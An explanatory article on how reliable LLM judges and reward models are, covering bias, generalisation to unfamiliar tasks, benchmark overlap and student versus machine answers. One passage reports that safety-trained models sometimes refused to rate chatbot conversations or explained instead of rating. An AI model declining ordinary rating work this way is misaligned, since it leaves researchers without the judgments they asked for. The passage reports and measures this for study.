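# LLM judges on unfamiliar tasks and creative writing: how reliable they are, and why

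## What is an LLM judge, and how is its reliability measured?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades text, usually text written by another language model. LLMs are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers use judges to score models on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), to give models feedback during training, and to label or filter data. The practice spread quickly after 2023 and is now the usual way to grade answers that no simple program can mark. How far to trust a verdict depends on the kind of judge, what it has to grade, and how the judge was tested.

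### What a judge receives and returns

*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes judging as R = J(C1, …, Cn), where a judge J takes n candidate texts and returns a result R. The judgment is pointwise with one candidate, pairwise with two, and listwise with more. The result can be a score for each candidate, a ranking, or a pick of the best. The judge normally also gets the question that the candidates answer and instructions on what to value. Some set-ups add a rubric (a written list of criteria) or a reference answer.

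In scoring, an LLM judge rates a single response. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that includes a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii. The judge receives the request, one finished post, and instructions to weigh qualities such as accuracy, depth and creativity, explain its assessment briefly, and end with a rating from 1 to 10. For example, it might write two sentences about the post's vivid scenery and thin cultural detail, then rate it 6.

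The same paper gives an example of a judge choosing between two answers. A customer buys five novels at $20, three history books at $30 and two philosophy books at $45. Answer A gives the total as $115 and answer B gives $295. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, picked B and called it correct. The right total is $280, which GPT-4 produced when Zheng and colleagues gave it the problem alone. When it saw the two wrong answers as well, it added 100, 90 and 90 and wrote 295. The choice of B is defensible, since B is closer, but if GPT-4 had given only a letter, readers couldn't have told that both answers were wrong.

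Comparing answers in pairs takes many judgments, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models. Ten models make 45 pairs per question, and twenty make 190. Scoring answers one at a time takes fewer judgments, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may shift with a different judge.

### Four kinds of judge

A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that is given instructions for judging but hasn't been trained to judge. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, includes a simple version of this judge, in which the model only states which of two answers it prefers, and a more elaborate one, in which it first writes its own answer to the question and then compares the two.

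A fine-tuned judge is a model that has had further training on examples of judgments. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) lists Prometheus 2, PandaLM and Auto-J among them. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training methods. Developers start with questions, pairs of answers, and the correct verdict for each pair. A "teacher" model writes judgments, each with an explanation and a verdict, and the developers sort these by whether the verdict is correct. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the judge to reproduce the correct judgments. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses a correct and an incorrect judgment of the same pair, and makes the correct one more probable relative to the other. Reinforcement learning doesn't need the teacher's explanations, because the judge writes its own judgments and receives a reward when the verdict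 is right. A small model trained in these ways can match a larger prompted one, though Soumik notes a concern about whether the training examples are broad enough.

A reward model in its standard form gives no reasons. It reads a question and one answer and puts out a single number. Developers build it from a language model by adding a small layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a score, and they train it on pairs in which people preferred one answer to the other. The training objective comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 account of paired comparisons. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it, the probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one is σ(r_c − r_r). Here r_c and r_r are the two scores, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss for one pair is

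loss = −log σ(r_c − r_r)

The penalty is large when the model scores the rejected answer above the chosen one, and it shrinks towards zero as the chosen answer's lead grows. It is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points, and 2.13 when it trails by two points. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing. A reward of 4.2 therefore means little until it is compared with the score of another answer to the same question. If the other answer scored 3.1, the model ranks it lower. To choose between two answers, one scores each separately with the reward model and takes the higher-scoring one, so their order cannot affect the result.

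A generative reward model writes its verdict as text, often after writing out its reasoning. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes models that write a critique and then give a score based on it. It reports that training failed when it started from an ordinary chat model, and concludes that the method needs a model that reasons before it responds. *Omni-Reward* (2025) computes the training reward by comparing the model's predicted preference with the true one. Fine-tuned judges are trained with a very similar reinforcement-learning method, so generative reward models differ little from them. People tend to say "reward model" when they plan to use the model's scores to train another model.

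### Why judges replaced human graders

Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer, so they are of little use when a question has many good answers. People can grade such answers, but Zheng and colleagues called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly" and asked whether GPT-4 could grade them instead. Six models answered the MT-Bench questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answers were better.

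When GPT-4 and a human both named a winner, they agreed 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two humans. This finding, usually quoted as "over 80% agreement", did much to popularize the method.

The figure excludes ties and cases in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. On the first part of the questions, that left 859 of 1,343 comparisons. When the rest were counted as ties, agreement between GPT-4 and people fell to 66%, compared with 63% between people and 33% for random guessing among three outcomes. Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the models being compared, from about 70% when they were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was far better. A judge's overall agreement rate therefore depends partly on which pairs were chosen for the test.

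*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that a judge's agreement with human labels proves little if the labels are poor, and points to vague instructions and shifting definitions in twenty years of human evaluation. This objection is strongest where human opinion is the only thing to check the judge against.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which can be human preferences or computed results, such as whether an answer matches the answer key. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the output labeled as better. Guessing gives 50% when there are no ties. For judges that give scores, researchers measure the distance from human scores, reporting the average squared error or the share of answers on which the judge is off by, say, two points or more.

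Accuracy can flatter a judge when one label is more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by luck alone, given how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 0 means agreement is at chance level, and 1 means it is perfect.

In an invented example, a reader and a judge compare 100 pairs of short stories. The reader prefers the first story in 70 pairs and the second in 30. The judge picks the first in 80 and the second in 20. They choose the same story in 80 pairs, so p_o is 0.80. Raters who picked at random at those rates would both choose the first story in 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 of pairs and the second in 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06, so p_e is 0.62. Kappa is then 0.18/0.38, or about 0.47. A judge that always picked the first story would match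 the reader on 70% of these pairs but have a kappa of zero. If both raters had split their choices evenly between first and second, 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60.

Accuracy and kappa are comparable only when they are calculated on the same pairs. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report in *Reliability without Validity* that raw agreement exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for 21 judges on MT-Bench. But they exclude ties from raw agreement and appear to include them in kappa, so chance correction accounts for only part of the gap.

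Neither number measures whether a judge would give the same verdict if run again. Measurement theory, which Chehbouni and colleagues borrow from the social sciences, distinguishes between reliability in the narrow sense, which means that repeated measurement gives the same result, and validity, which means that the result captures what it should. A judge can be reliable without being valid. In tests by Norman and colleagues, the small model Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for consistency across repeated runs, the highest in the group, but also had the strongest tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt.

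### Position bias and length bias

That tendency is called position bias. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) uses the term "position flip" for a case where swapping the two candidates changes which one the judge prefers. Detecting a flip normally requires judging each pair twice, once in each order. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, so that the two answers were very similar, and then swapped their order. GPT-4 kept the same verdict in only 65% of cases, and an early Claude model in 24%. Their remedy, which is still standard, is to judge each pair in both orders, count a win only if the same answer wins both times, and otherwise call it a tie. This doubles the cost. It also means that a pair judged correctly in only one order is scored as wrong whenever the reference label has a winner, because the result counts as a tie.

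How much position bias still matters in 2026 depends on the judge and the text, so a judge that passes on one kind of text may need checking again on another. Soumik calls the bias negligible, at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 means always favouring one position, but measured it on pairs of identical answers. That is an easy test, because the 2023 judges also called identical answers ties, yet changed their verdicts when merely similar answers were swapped. Norman and colleagues used real MT-Bench pairs and found that the rate of choosing the first answer differed from one half by 0.002 to 0.192, depending on the judge. Swapping the answers also changed verdicts more often on harder material, on average for about 10% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of their milder cases (0.041), but in *BayesJudge* (2026), which tested judges on news summaries, it chose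 the second summary in 794 of the 908 comparisons where order swayed it.

Length bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of merit, and swapping the order of the answers doesn't remove it. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained numbered lists and padded each with a reworded copy of its own list. GPT-3.5 and the early Claude preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it only 9% of the time. Soumik ran a similar test with answers expanded to nearly three times their length. On a scale from −1 (always the shorter) to +1 (always the longer), Llama 3.3 scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter answers at −0.12. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict for the same models, but they used ordinary answers under a single set of instructions,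 where length and quality vary together. Soumik's padded pairs isolate length better, so the low correlations are weak evidence that the bias has gone.

### What "out-of-distribution" means for a judge

Data is in-distribution for a judge when it resembles the data on which somebody trained or validated that judge, and out-of-distribution when it does not. For a prompted judge, which has no judge-specific training data, the useful comparison is with the validation data. Singh and colleagues treat a judge's input as coming from two sources, a distribution of questions and a distribution of responses, either of which can shift while the other stays put. Their scheme extends naturally to five things that can change:

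- The task: a judge trained on answers to maths problems has to compare two poems.
- The question: the task is still maths, but the problems are new, harder or from another branch.
- The model that wrote the answer: a newer model has a different style and makes different mistakes.
- The kind of author: a person wrote the text, where the judge's earlier material came from machines.
- The criterion: the same word now asks for something else.

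An LLM judge's reliability can depend on who wrote the answers it grades. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving four judges 224 exam answers from high-school students and 224 machine-written answers to the same problems. All four judges' marks differed more from expert marks on the students' answers.

Papers sometimes use the same name for different criteria. Chehbouni and colleagues compared how papers asked about "fluency" on one well-known set of news summaries. Under the original instructions, human graders judged the grammar and writing of individual sentences on a scale from 1 to 5. One later paper added spelling, punctuation and word choice, and used a scale from 1 to 3. Another asked which summary was "more fluent" without defining the term.

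All five changes affect how familiar a task is to the judge. Whether the task has a checkable answer is a separate matter. The student exams were unfamiliar but checkable. Each problem came with a reference solution and a step-by-step marking scheme, and when a second person re-marked 50 of the answers, the two human marks always differed by less than two points. By contrast, a new pair of short stories would be familiar to a judge trained on thousands of such pairs labelled with readers' preferences, but it would have no answer key, and readers might disagree about it. If a judge trained on maths is given its first sonnet, the task is both unfamiliar and uncheckable, and the judge's accuracy alone cannot show which of the two caused its errors. The distinction matters because training on more student scripts might well fix the exam problem, whereas training on more stories would teach the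 judge whose taste to predict without making that taste correct.

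## Do fine-tuned judges work on tasks they were not trained on?

The gains from fine-tuning a judge carry over only in part to tasks it was not trained on. A fine-tuned judge keeps most of those gains when the questions are new or the answers come from newer models, as long as the task stays the same. Early fine-tuned judges did far worse when the format of the judgment or the criterion changed. Later ones, trained by reinforcement learning or on more varied data, do better on many outside benchmarks, but in most of those benchmarks the judge still picks the better of two answers.

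### Four judges on each other's tests

Huang, Qu and colleagues provided the first systematic evidence of the problem in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, posted in March 2024 and later published in the Findings of ACL 2025, a language-technology conference. They ran four publicly released judges on each other's test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM choose between two answers, Prometheus scores a single answer, and Auto-J can do both. All four are small, with 7 or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They also prompted GPT-4 to judge the same test sets.

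| Judge | JudgeLM's test (accuracy) | PandaLM's test (accuracy) | Auto-J's test (agreement) | Prometheus's test (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

The correlation in the last column is 1 when a judge's scores rise and fall exactly with the reference scores, and 0 when the two are unrelated. On their own test sets, three of the judges came within seven points of GPT-4, and Prometheus beat it. GPT-4 supplied the reference labels for the JudgeLM and Prometheus tests, so those two results partly measure how well a judge imitates GPT-4.

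Changing the task format hurt performance most. Prometheus was trained to score single answers, and when it had to choose between two, its accuracy fell to between 16% and 29%. Huang and colleagues then had it score the two answers separately and counted the higher-scoring one as its choice, which raised accuracy to between 45% and 54%. So Prometheus could still distinguish better answers from worse ones to some extent, but it couldn't follow the unfamiliar instruction. JudgeLM and PandaLM had the opposite problem and were poor at scoring single answers. Moving to another test in the same format usually hurt performance less, and Auto-J even beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test.

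The judges also did badly on conversations longer than the single exchanges they had all trained on. On MT-Bench's two-part conversations, the four judges scored between 49% and 55% accuracy, compared with 67% for GPT-4.

Another test used LLMBar, a collection of answer pairs in which only one answer follows the instruction. In four of its five sets, the wrong answer is more polished, for example longer or more fluent. The fine-tuned judges chose correctly in 17% to 47% of these pairs, and GPT-4 in 64% to 77%. Guessing would give 50%, so polish must have swayed the fine-tuned judges.

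Huang and colleagues then changed the criterion, asking Auto-J whether answers were factually correct. It was right 58% of the time on question answering, 53% on summaries and 63% on dialogue, while GPT-4 scored 73%, 72% and 85%. Auto-J did just as well, or slightly better, with its original prompt, which doesn't mention factual accuracy. It seems to have applied the same general standard of quality whatever criterion it was given. JudgeLM and PandaLM were similarly rigid, and kept to their original output format even when told to explain first and decide afterwards.

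The wording of the prompt sometimes affected how well the judges did. On pairs that tested safety, Auto-J scored 72% with its general prompt and 87% with one that asked about safety. Huang and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they conclude that the judges had lost their general ability to understand instructions.

### Are these judges just classifiers?

Huang and colleagues' explanation is that fine-tuning turned each judge into a task-specific classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of labels. A spam filter, for example, labels email as spam or not spam, and a user can't instruct it to sort messages by urgency instead. A judge of this kind would read two answers and output "first" or "second" based on whatever features predicted the labels in its training data, and the written instructions would have little effect.

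To test the idea, they trained three new models on each judge's data. The first was Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chat model that wrote its verdict as text. The second was Vicuna with its text output replaced by a small layer that could only produce a label or a score. The third was DeBERTa, a model about 20 times smaller that people mostly use for classification. On JudgeLM's test the three scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%, and on PandaLM's 72.4%, 70.9% and 72.3%. DeBERTa fell well behind only on Auto-J's test, probably because many of the texts were too long for it. The three models' verdicts were also much more similar to each other than to GPT-4's.

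This is good evidence that the judges' own tests don't require a language model's wider abilities, but weaker evidence about other tasks, because models that learn from the same labels will tend to agree on similar data, whatever goes on inside them. Huang and colleagues also didn't run the original models, before judge training, on the unfamiliar tests. Some of the gap to GPT-4 may exist because models of this size are weaker, and fine-tuning may have done less damage than the comparison suggests. The best support for the classifier account is that changing the instructions often made no difference.

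If the account is right, a fine-tuned judge is still useful on cases that resemble its training data, as long as we can tell which cases those are. Huang and colleagues used the judge's uncertainty, measured by how widely it spreads probability over possible next words, and sent the less certain half of the cases to GPT-4. This raised JudgeLM's average over four test sets from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to the 78.9% GPT-4 reached alone.

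### New writers and new questions

Huang and colleagues often changed several things at once in their tests. In work presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, Singh and colleagues kept the task and format fixed and changed only the questions or who answered them.

Singh and colleagues used two sets of questions with known answers. DeepScaleR has 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems, and MMLU-Pro has 12,000 multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, including law, psychology and philosophy. Nine models answered each question 20 times. On DeepScaleR, four mostly older models were right 17% to 26% of the time and five mostly newer ones 42% to 50%, so they call the groups weak and strong. Judges saw pairs of answers from the same model, one correct and one incorrect, so they could not simply favour the style of a better writer.

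The judges were fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, though only the last two were used for MMLU-Pro. GPT-4o was the teacher, and the judges were trained with supervised fine-tuning, DPO, or both. Each judge was trained on answers from either weak or strong writers, with 70,000 examples for DeepScaleR and 10,000 for MMLU-Pro. The weak and strong sets used the same questions, and no judge was trained on answers from its own base model. A judgment counted as correct only if the judge chose the right answer in both presentation orders, so random guessing would score about 25%.

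The table gives the range of changes in accuracy, in percentage points, across judges and recipes.

| What changed | DeepScaleR | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Judge trained on weak writers, tested on strong ones instead of weak ones | −6.2 to −0.9 | −1.8 to −0.1 |
| Test on strong writers, judge trained on strong ones instead of weak ones | +0.3 to +7.6 | +1.3 to +4.4 |
| Test on weak writers, judge trained on strong ones instead of weak ones | −3.3 to +2.1 | −0.2 to +1.4 |
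| Judge trained on strong writers, tested on weak ones instead of strong ones | −3.4 to +1.9 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Test on unseen questions instead of seen ones | −10.2 to +0.6 | −4.5 to −1.2 |

With 2,500 pairs per test, chance alone can shift a score by about two points, so the averages are more reliable than any single score.

Judges trained on weak writers' pairs kept almost all of their improvement when they judged strong writers' pairs. On DeepScaleR, the training raised accuracy by an average of 19.4 points on weak writers' pairs and 19.3 points on strong writers' pairs. All of these judges still did worse on the strong writers' pairs, by an average of 3.6 points, and Singh and colleagues take this as a failure to generalise. But the three base models, which had no judge training, also scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on those pairs, which suggests that the pairs are harder.

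Training on strong writers would still have helped an outdated judge more. Judges trained on strong writers beat those trained on weak ones by an average of 4.1 points on the strong writers' pairs and trailed by only 1.1 on the weak writers' pairs. Mistral-24B, trained with both methods together, is typical: it scored 65.2% on strong writers and 71.4% on weak ones after training on weak writers, and 71.1% and 68.5% after training on strong writers.

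This asymmetry probably arises because strong writers make subtler mistakes. A judge trained to find one bad step in an otherwise sound proof can usually find cruder errors too, but a judge that has mostly seen crude errors has had less practice with subtle ones. Singh and colleagues didn't examine the mistakes, so this is an inference from the difficulty of the pairs. Unfamiliarity also matters a little. The untrained models did better on the weak writers' pairs, yet eight of the nine DeepScaleR judges trained on strong writers did worse on them.

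Developers might prefer updating an old judge to training a new one. Singh and colleagues tried this on DeepScaleR with DPO, giving each judge trained on weak writers a further round of training on strong ones. The accuracy gap between the two groups shrank, which they describe as more balanced adaptation, but for Ministral and Mistral-24B this was mainly because accuracy on weak writers fell. On strong writers, the update gained 3.3 points for Llama, 0.7 for Mistral-24B and nothing for Ministral, and all three judges remained 3.7 to 4.3 points behind those trained on strong writers from the start. These scores, from the paper's appendix, contradict its conclusion that the advantage of starting afresh largely disappears for two of the three models. The update lasted about 1,000 training steps, compared with 2,800 for a new judge, so a longer one might do better.

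New questions caused the largest drops in accuracy. Singh and colleagues compared judges' accuracy on fresh answers to training questions with their accuracy on answers to unseen questions. On DeepScaleR, accuracy averaged 4.9 points lower on the unseen questions, and the most accurate judge fell from 81.3% to 71.1%. Difficulty can't explain the drop, because the untrained models scored almost the same on both sets. The judges had probably retained something about particular problems, such as the right answer. But the most accurate judge's base model scored 38.0% on the unseen questions, so most of that judge's skill didn't come from memory.

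### Training data that overlaps with the benchmark

If familiar questions can add five points to a judge's score, a benchmark whose questions resemble the judge's training data may make it seem to generalize better than it does. The main example is RewardBench, a widely used set of about 3,000 answer pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning.

In *OpenReward*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared RewardBench with the training data of RM-R1, JudgeLRM and RRM, three judges that reason before giving a verdict. They converted each text into a list of numbers that roughly captures its topic, then plotted the texts on a map where similar ones lie close together. The training data of all three judges overlapped heavily with RewardBench, while the data for their own judge, OpenRM, hardly overlapped. They also built new pairs of long answers about encyclopedia topics, science and medicine. RM-R1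 was right on 54% of these and JudgeLRM on 50%, compared with 68% and 74% on RewardBench.

The comparison doesn't establish that overlap caused that fall. Two texts can lie close together on the map because they share a topic, even if the questions differ. The new pairs were also hard for general-purpose models such as GPT-4o, which scored 54%. And OpenRM, without the overlap, scored 78% on RewardBench, higher than RM-R1 and JudgeLRM.

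Matching exact wording is a stricter check. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) searched training prompts for runs of seven or more words that also appear in RewardBench. They found 5,402 matching prompts in their own training set and 15,349 in Preference 700K, which many other developers use. When they removed most of the matches from their own data and retrained two reward models, the scores rose slightly, from 92.5% to 93.1% for the smaller model and from 93.8% to 94.3% for the larger. Here, at least, the overlap had not inflated the scores.

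This seems to conflict with Singh and colleagues' finding on seen questions, but the labels may explain the difference. A maths problem has the same right answer every time, so remembering it helps. Another reward model had labelled the prompts that Liu and colleagues removed, and they suspect that many of its labels conflicted with RewardBench's. Seeing a benchmark question in training helps a judge only if the training data and the benchmark agree on which answer is better.

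A newer version of the benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), reduces the overlap but doesn't show how much it mattered. About 70% of its prompts come from previously unused questions by real users, and models score about 20 points lower than on the original. But the judge now has to find the best of four answers instead of two. The larger Skywork model scored 93.8% on RewardBench and 75.8% on RewardBench 2. If a judge prefers the right answer to one wrong answer 93.8% of the time and its errors are independent, it will prefer the right answer to all three wrong ones 82.5% of the time (0.938³). The extra answers could therefore account for more than half of that model's drop, even before harder or less familiar questions have any effect.

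### What reinforcement learning and broader data change

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, compare the same model before and after judge training, which Huang and colleagues did not do. They trained it with reinforcement learning on 22,000 pairs of answers, 17,000 to ordinary user requests and 5,000 to maths problems. User requests often have no answer key, so to ensure that every pair had a known better answer, they produced the worse one by having a model respond to a distorted version of the request.

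The larger judge, fine-tuned from Llama 3.3 70B, improved on all the benchmarks, with the largest gains where an answer can be checked. Its accuracy rose from 48.6% to 60.0% on JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, and from 52.2% to 69.3% on FollowBenchEval, which tests whether answers meet several requirements at once. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, it rose only from 65.9% to 66.3%, though a smaller version of the judge gained four points there.

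These benchmarks contain new questions, partly on new subjects, and some apply new criteria. But they don't require a new kind of judgment, because the judge still chooses between two answers, as in the training data. Whitehouse and colleagues also chose their final model by its score on RewardBench, so that benchmark wasn't fully held out.

A fine-tuned judge that beats its base model doesn't necessarily beat other models. *JudgePanel* (2026) found that specialised judges didn't consistently outperform general-purpose models across four benchmarks. On RewardBench, for instance, the specialised DeepSeek-GRM-27B scored 79.2%, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B, which had no judge training, scored 84.5%.

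A judge can be trained on several kinds of judgment. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, collected 2.5 million examples of five kinds: choosing between two answers, finding the faulty step in a solution, checking an answer with a reference, checking one without a reference, and giving a score. The model wrote four judgments for each example, and they trained it on one of the correct ones. The resulting judge, FARE-20B, beat its base model on all five of their tests of choosing between answers. The largest gain was on When2Call, which covers the use of outside software tools and where accuracy rose from 61.3% to 76.7%, just above GPT-5's 75.8%.

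On the same test, two versions of RM-R1 scored 19.9% and 23.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. RM-R1 had been trained to judge with reinforcement learning, and it was choosing between two answers as usual, so neither the training method nor the familiar format was enough for it to judge a new subject well. FARE did well, but its broader training data included tool calls into which Xu and colleagues had deliberately inserted errors, so the task was already familiar. Its result therefore doesn't show how it would do on a task missing from its training data. Xu and colleagues trained FARE further before using it to judge test cases for code.

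Few of these experiments test the change of format that Prometheus failed to handle. One exception is *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), in which judges trained to answer yes or no about a single image had to choose between two. Both tasks used the same criteria, which were whether an image matched its description and whether it was safe. A judge trained by supervised fine-tuning struggled with the pairs, while one trained by reinforcement learning handled them better. A plausible reason is that a judge trained to reproduce set responses also learns their format. But among the text judges in *JudgePanel*, those trained by reinforcement learning alone were less accurate than judges of similar size that had also had supervised training.

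## Do general-purpose judges hold up when the task or the author changes?

A prompted judge can usually follow an unfamiliar instruction, which many fine-tuned judges can't, but its agreement with people varies so widely between tasks that a good result on one is weak evidence of how it will do on another. When judging research ideas that have no answer key, most models did about as well as chance. Accuracy also varies with who wrote the answer. On the same maths problems, three of four recent judges made clearly more large marking errors on students' answers than on machine-written ones, for reasons that are still uncertain.

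### One judge, many tasks

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared 11 models as judges across an unusually wide range of tasks. JUDGE-BENCH, their collection of 20 datasets, contains over 70,000 pieces of language rated by people. Some raters decided whether a sentence was grammatical or a message toxic, and others scored translations, summaries, recipes or step-by-step reasoning. Bavaresco and colleagues gave the models the raters' original instructions where they could find them, and told the models to answer without explaining.

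The models, which include GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Their absolute scores are therefore out of date, but how much a single model's scores changed from task to task is still useful.

The table shows some of GPT-4o's results, using Cohen's kappa for ratings in categories and Spearman's correlation for graded ratings. Spearman's correlation compares the judge's ranking of the items with people's. The last column shows how closely a single human rater matched the group's combined ratings, where the data allowed an estimate.

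| What people rated | Measure | GPT-4o | Single human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer follows the instruction, ordinary pairs | kappa | 0.84 | – |
| Which answer follows the instruction, misleading pairs | kappa | 0.58 | – |
| Whether a summary is factually consistent | kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Whether a chatbot conversation is safe | kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |
| Quality of recipes | correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
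| Quality of news summaries | correlation | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Quality of replies in a chat about a set topic | correlation | 0.26 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o's kappa averaged 0.28 across all the categorical datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.32. Kappa varied less between models than between tasks, with a standard deviation between models of about 0.13 on a typical dataset.

Disagreement among the human raters explains only part of this spread. The raters agreed with each other about as well on chat replies as on recipes, but GPT-4o did far better on recipes.

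The negative score for safety means GPT-4o agreed with the raters less often than expected by chance. Bavaresco and colleagues attribute this partly to safety training, which makes some models refuse to answer or give an explanation instead of a rating. They replaced each unusable answer with a random one. But random answers pull kappa towards zero, not below it, so the ratings the models did give must have tended to disagree with the raters'.

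In one group of datasets, people rated step-by-step reasoning that models had written for four sets of questions, which differed mainly in subject. GPT-4o's correlation with the graded ratings was 0.82 for school maths, 0.57 for each of two sets of reading questions, and 0.49 for questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Validating the judge on maths alone would have greatly overestimated how well it agreed with people on the other sets.

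Bavaresco and colleagues also report that, on graded ratings, every model agreed more with non-experts than with experts. They suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, which models pick up easily, but call this speculative. The evidence is weak because the two groups mostly rated different things. Experts scored machine translations, for example, while non-experts judged whether a reply belonged in a telephone conversation. On one set of 350 conversations that both groups rated for safety, GPT-4o's kappa was almost the same with the experts (−0.20) as with the non-experts (−0.22).

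The same problem affects their comparison of authors. All the models agreed with people more on human-written text than on machine-written text. But much of the human-written text consisted of items such as single sentences to check for grammar, while the machine-written text included summaries and translations. The author and the task changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

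### The same maths problems, different authors

The exam study by Mao and colleagues does hold the task fixed, and its result suggests the opposite. It covers 14 high-school problems, on topics such as trigonometry and sequences, with 16 student answers and 16 machine-written answers to each. Each judge saw the problem, the answer, and the reference solution with its marking scheme, and had to reason before giving a score.

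The table shows each judge's mean squared error and how often it was off by two points or more. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so a one-point error counts as 1 and a three-point error as 9.

| Judge | Squared error, machine answers | Squared error, student answers | Off by 2+, machine answers | Off by 2+, student answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.24 | 2.96 | 12.8% | 28.7% |
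| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 1.42 | 2.67 | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.55 | 5.28 | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.12 | 7.57 | 43.4% | 48.7% |

The paper's headline comparison, an error of 2.96 on student answers against about 1.17 on machine answers, covers only Gemini 3 Pro, and the results table gives the second figure as 1.24. Two other judges show a similar gap. DeepSeek-V3.2 marked both kinds of answer poorly. With 224 answers in each set, chance could easily produce its five-point difference in large errors, though like the others it gave the exact mark less often on student answers. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the other judges' differences of 9 to 16 points. The marking scheme was clear enough to apply, since the squared error between two human markers on student answers was only 0.18.

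Mao and colleagues think students' mistakes are harder to judge because they are less like the models' training data. They support this with two measurements of the passages where answers lost marks.

The first maps the passages by similarity, as Hu and colleagues did with training data. Machine-written mistakes were more tightly packed than students' mistakes, with an average distance to their nearest neighbours of 0.114 compared with 0.176. They also formed many more distinct clusters.

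The second measures how surprising the mistakes are. Mao and colleagues split each faulty passage into steps, gave a small language model the steps so far, and checked which words it predicted next. A step counted as predictable if any word or symbol in it was among those predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictability averaged 0.33 for machine-written mistakes and 0.11 for students' mistakes. Perplexity, a more standard measure that is higher for more surprising text, was 17 for the machines' mistakes and 90 for the students'. Two other small models gave results in the same direction.

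These measurements show that the two groups of mistakes differ, but not that the difference causes the marking errors. A more direct test would be to check whether judges most often misjudge the most surprising student answers.

The tight clusters may also partly reflect how Mao and colleagues produced the machine answers. The student answers to each problem came from many different people, while the machine answers came from a handful of fairly small models, several of which answered the same problem two or three times. A model that answers twice with little randomness tends to repeat its mistakes. When Mao and colleagues left out the Qwen models, neighbouring machine mistakes were still closer together than student mistakes, but the distance between them rose from 65% to 85% of the distance for students.

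The researchers tested whether untidy presentation caused the misjudgments by having a model rewrite student work in a textbook style while keeping every mistake and omission. Of 72 answers that Gemini had misjudged by at least two points, it still misjudged 64 by that much after rewriting, which is fair evidence that messy wording isn't the main problem. The test also revealed a different weakness in the surprise measure. When they rewrote the faulty steps in the same way, perplexity rose from 90 to 261, even though the reasoning was meant to stay the same. Perplexity evidently depends strongly on wording, so it doesn't cleanly measure how unusual a student's reasoning is.

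Leniency is a simpler explanation and fits the individual cases better. Mao and colleagues examined the 64 student answers on which Gemini was off by two points or more. The dispute was over how heavily to penalise a mistake in 26 of them, gaps in the logic in 20, and skipped steps or non-standard working in 18.

One student simplified 2 sin x cos x to 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini labeled this a major error but still gave credit for later work on the wrong function. It awarded 11 points out of 14, and the expert awarded 2. Another student wrote that three sides of a triangle were equal "by the Law of Cosines" without showing the algebra. Gemini treated the missing step as implied and gave full marks, while the expert gave 9 out of 14.

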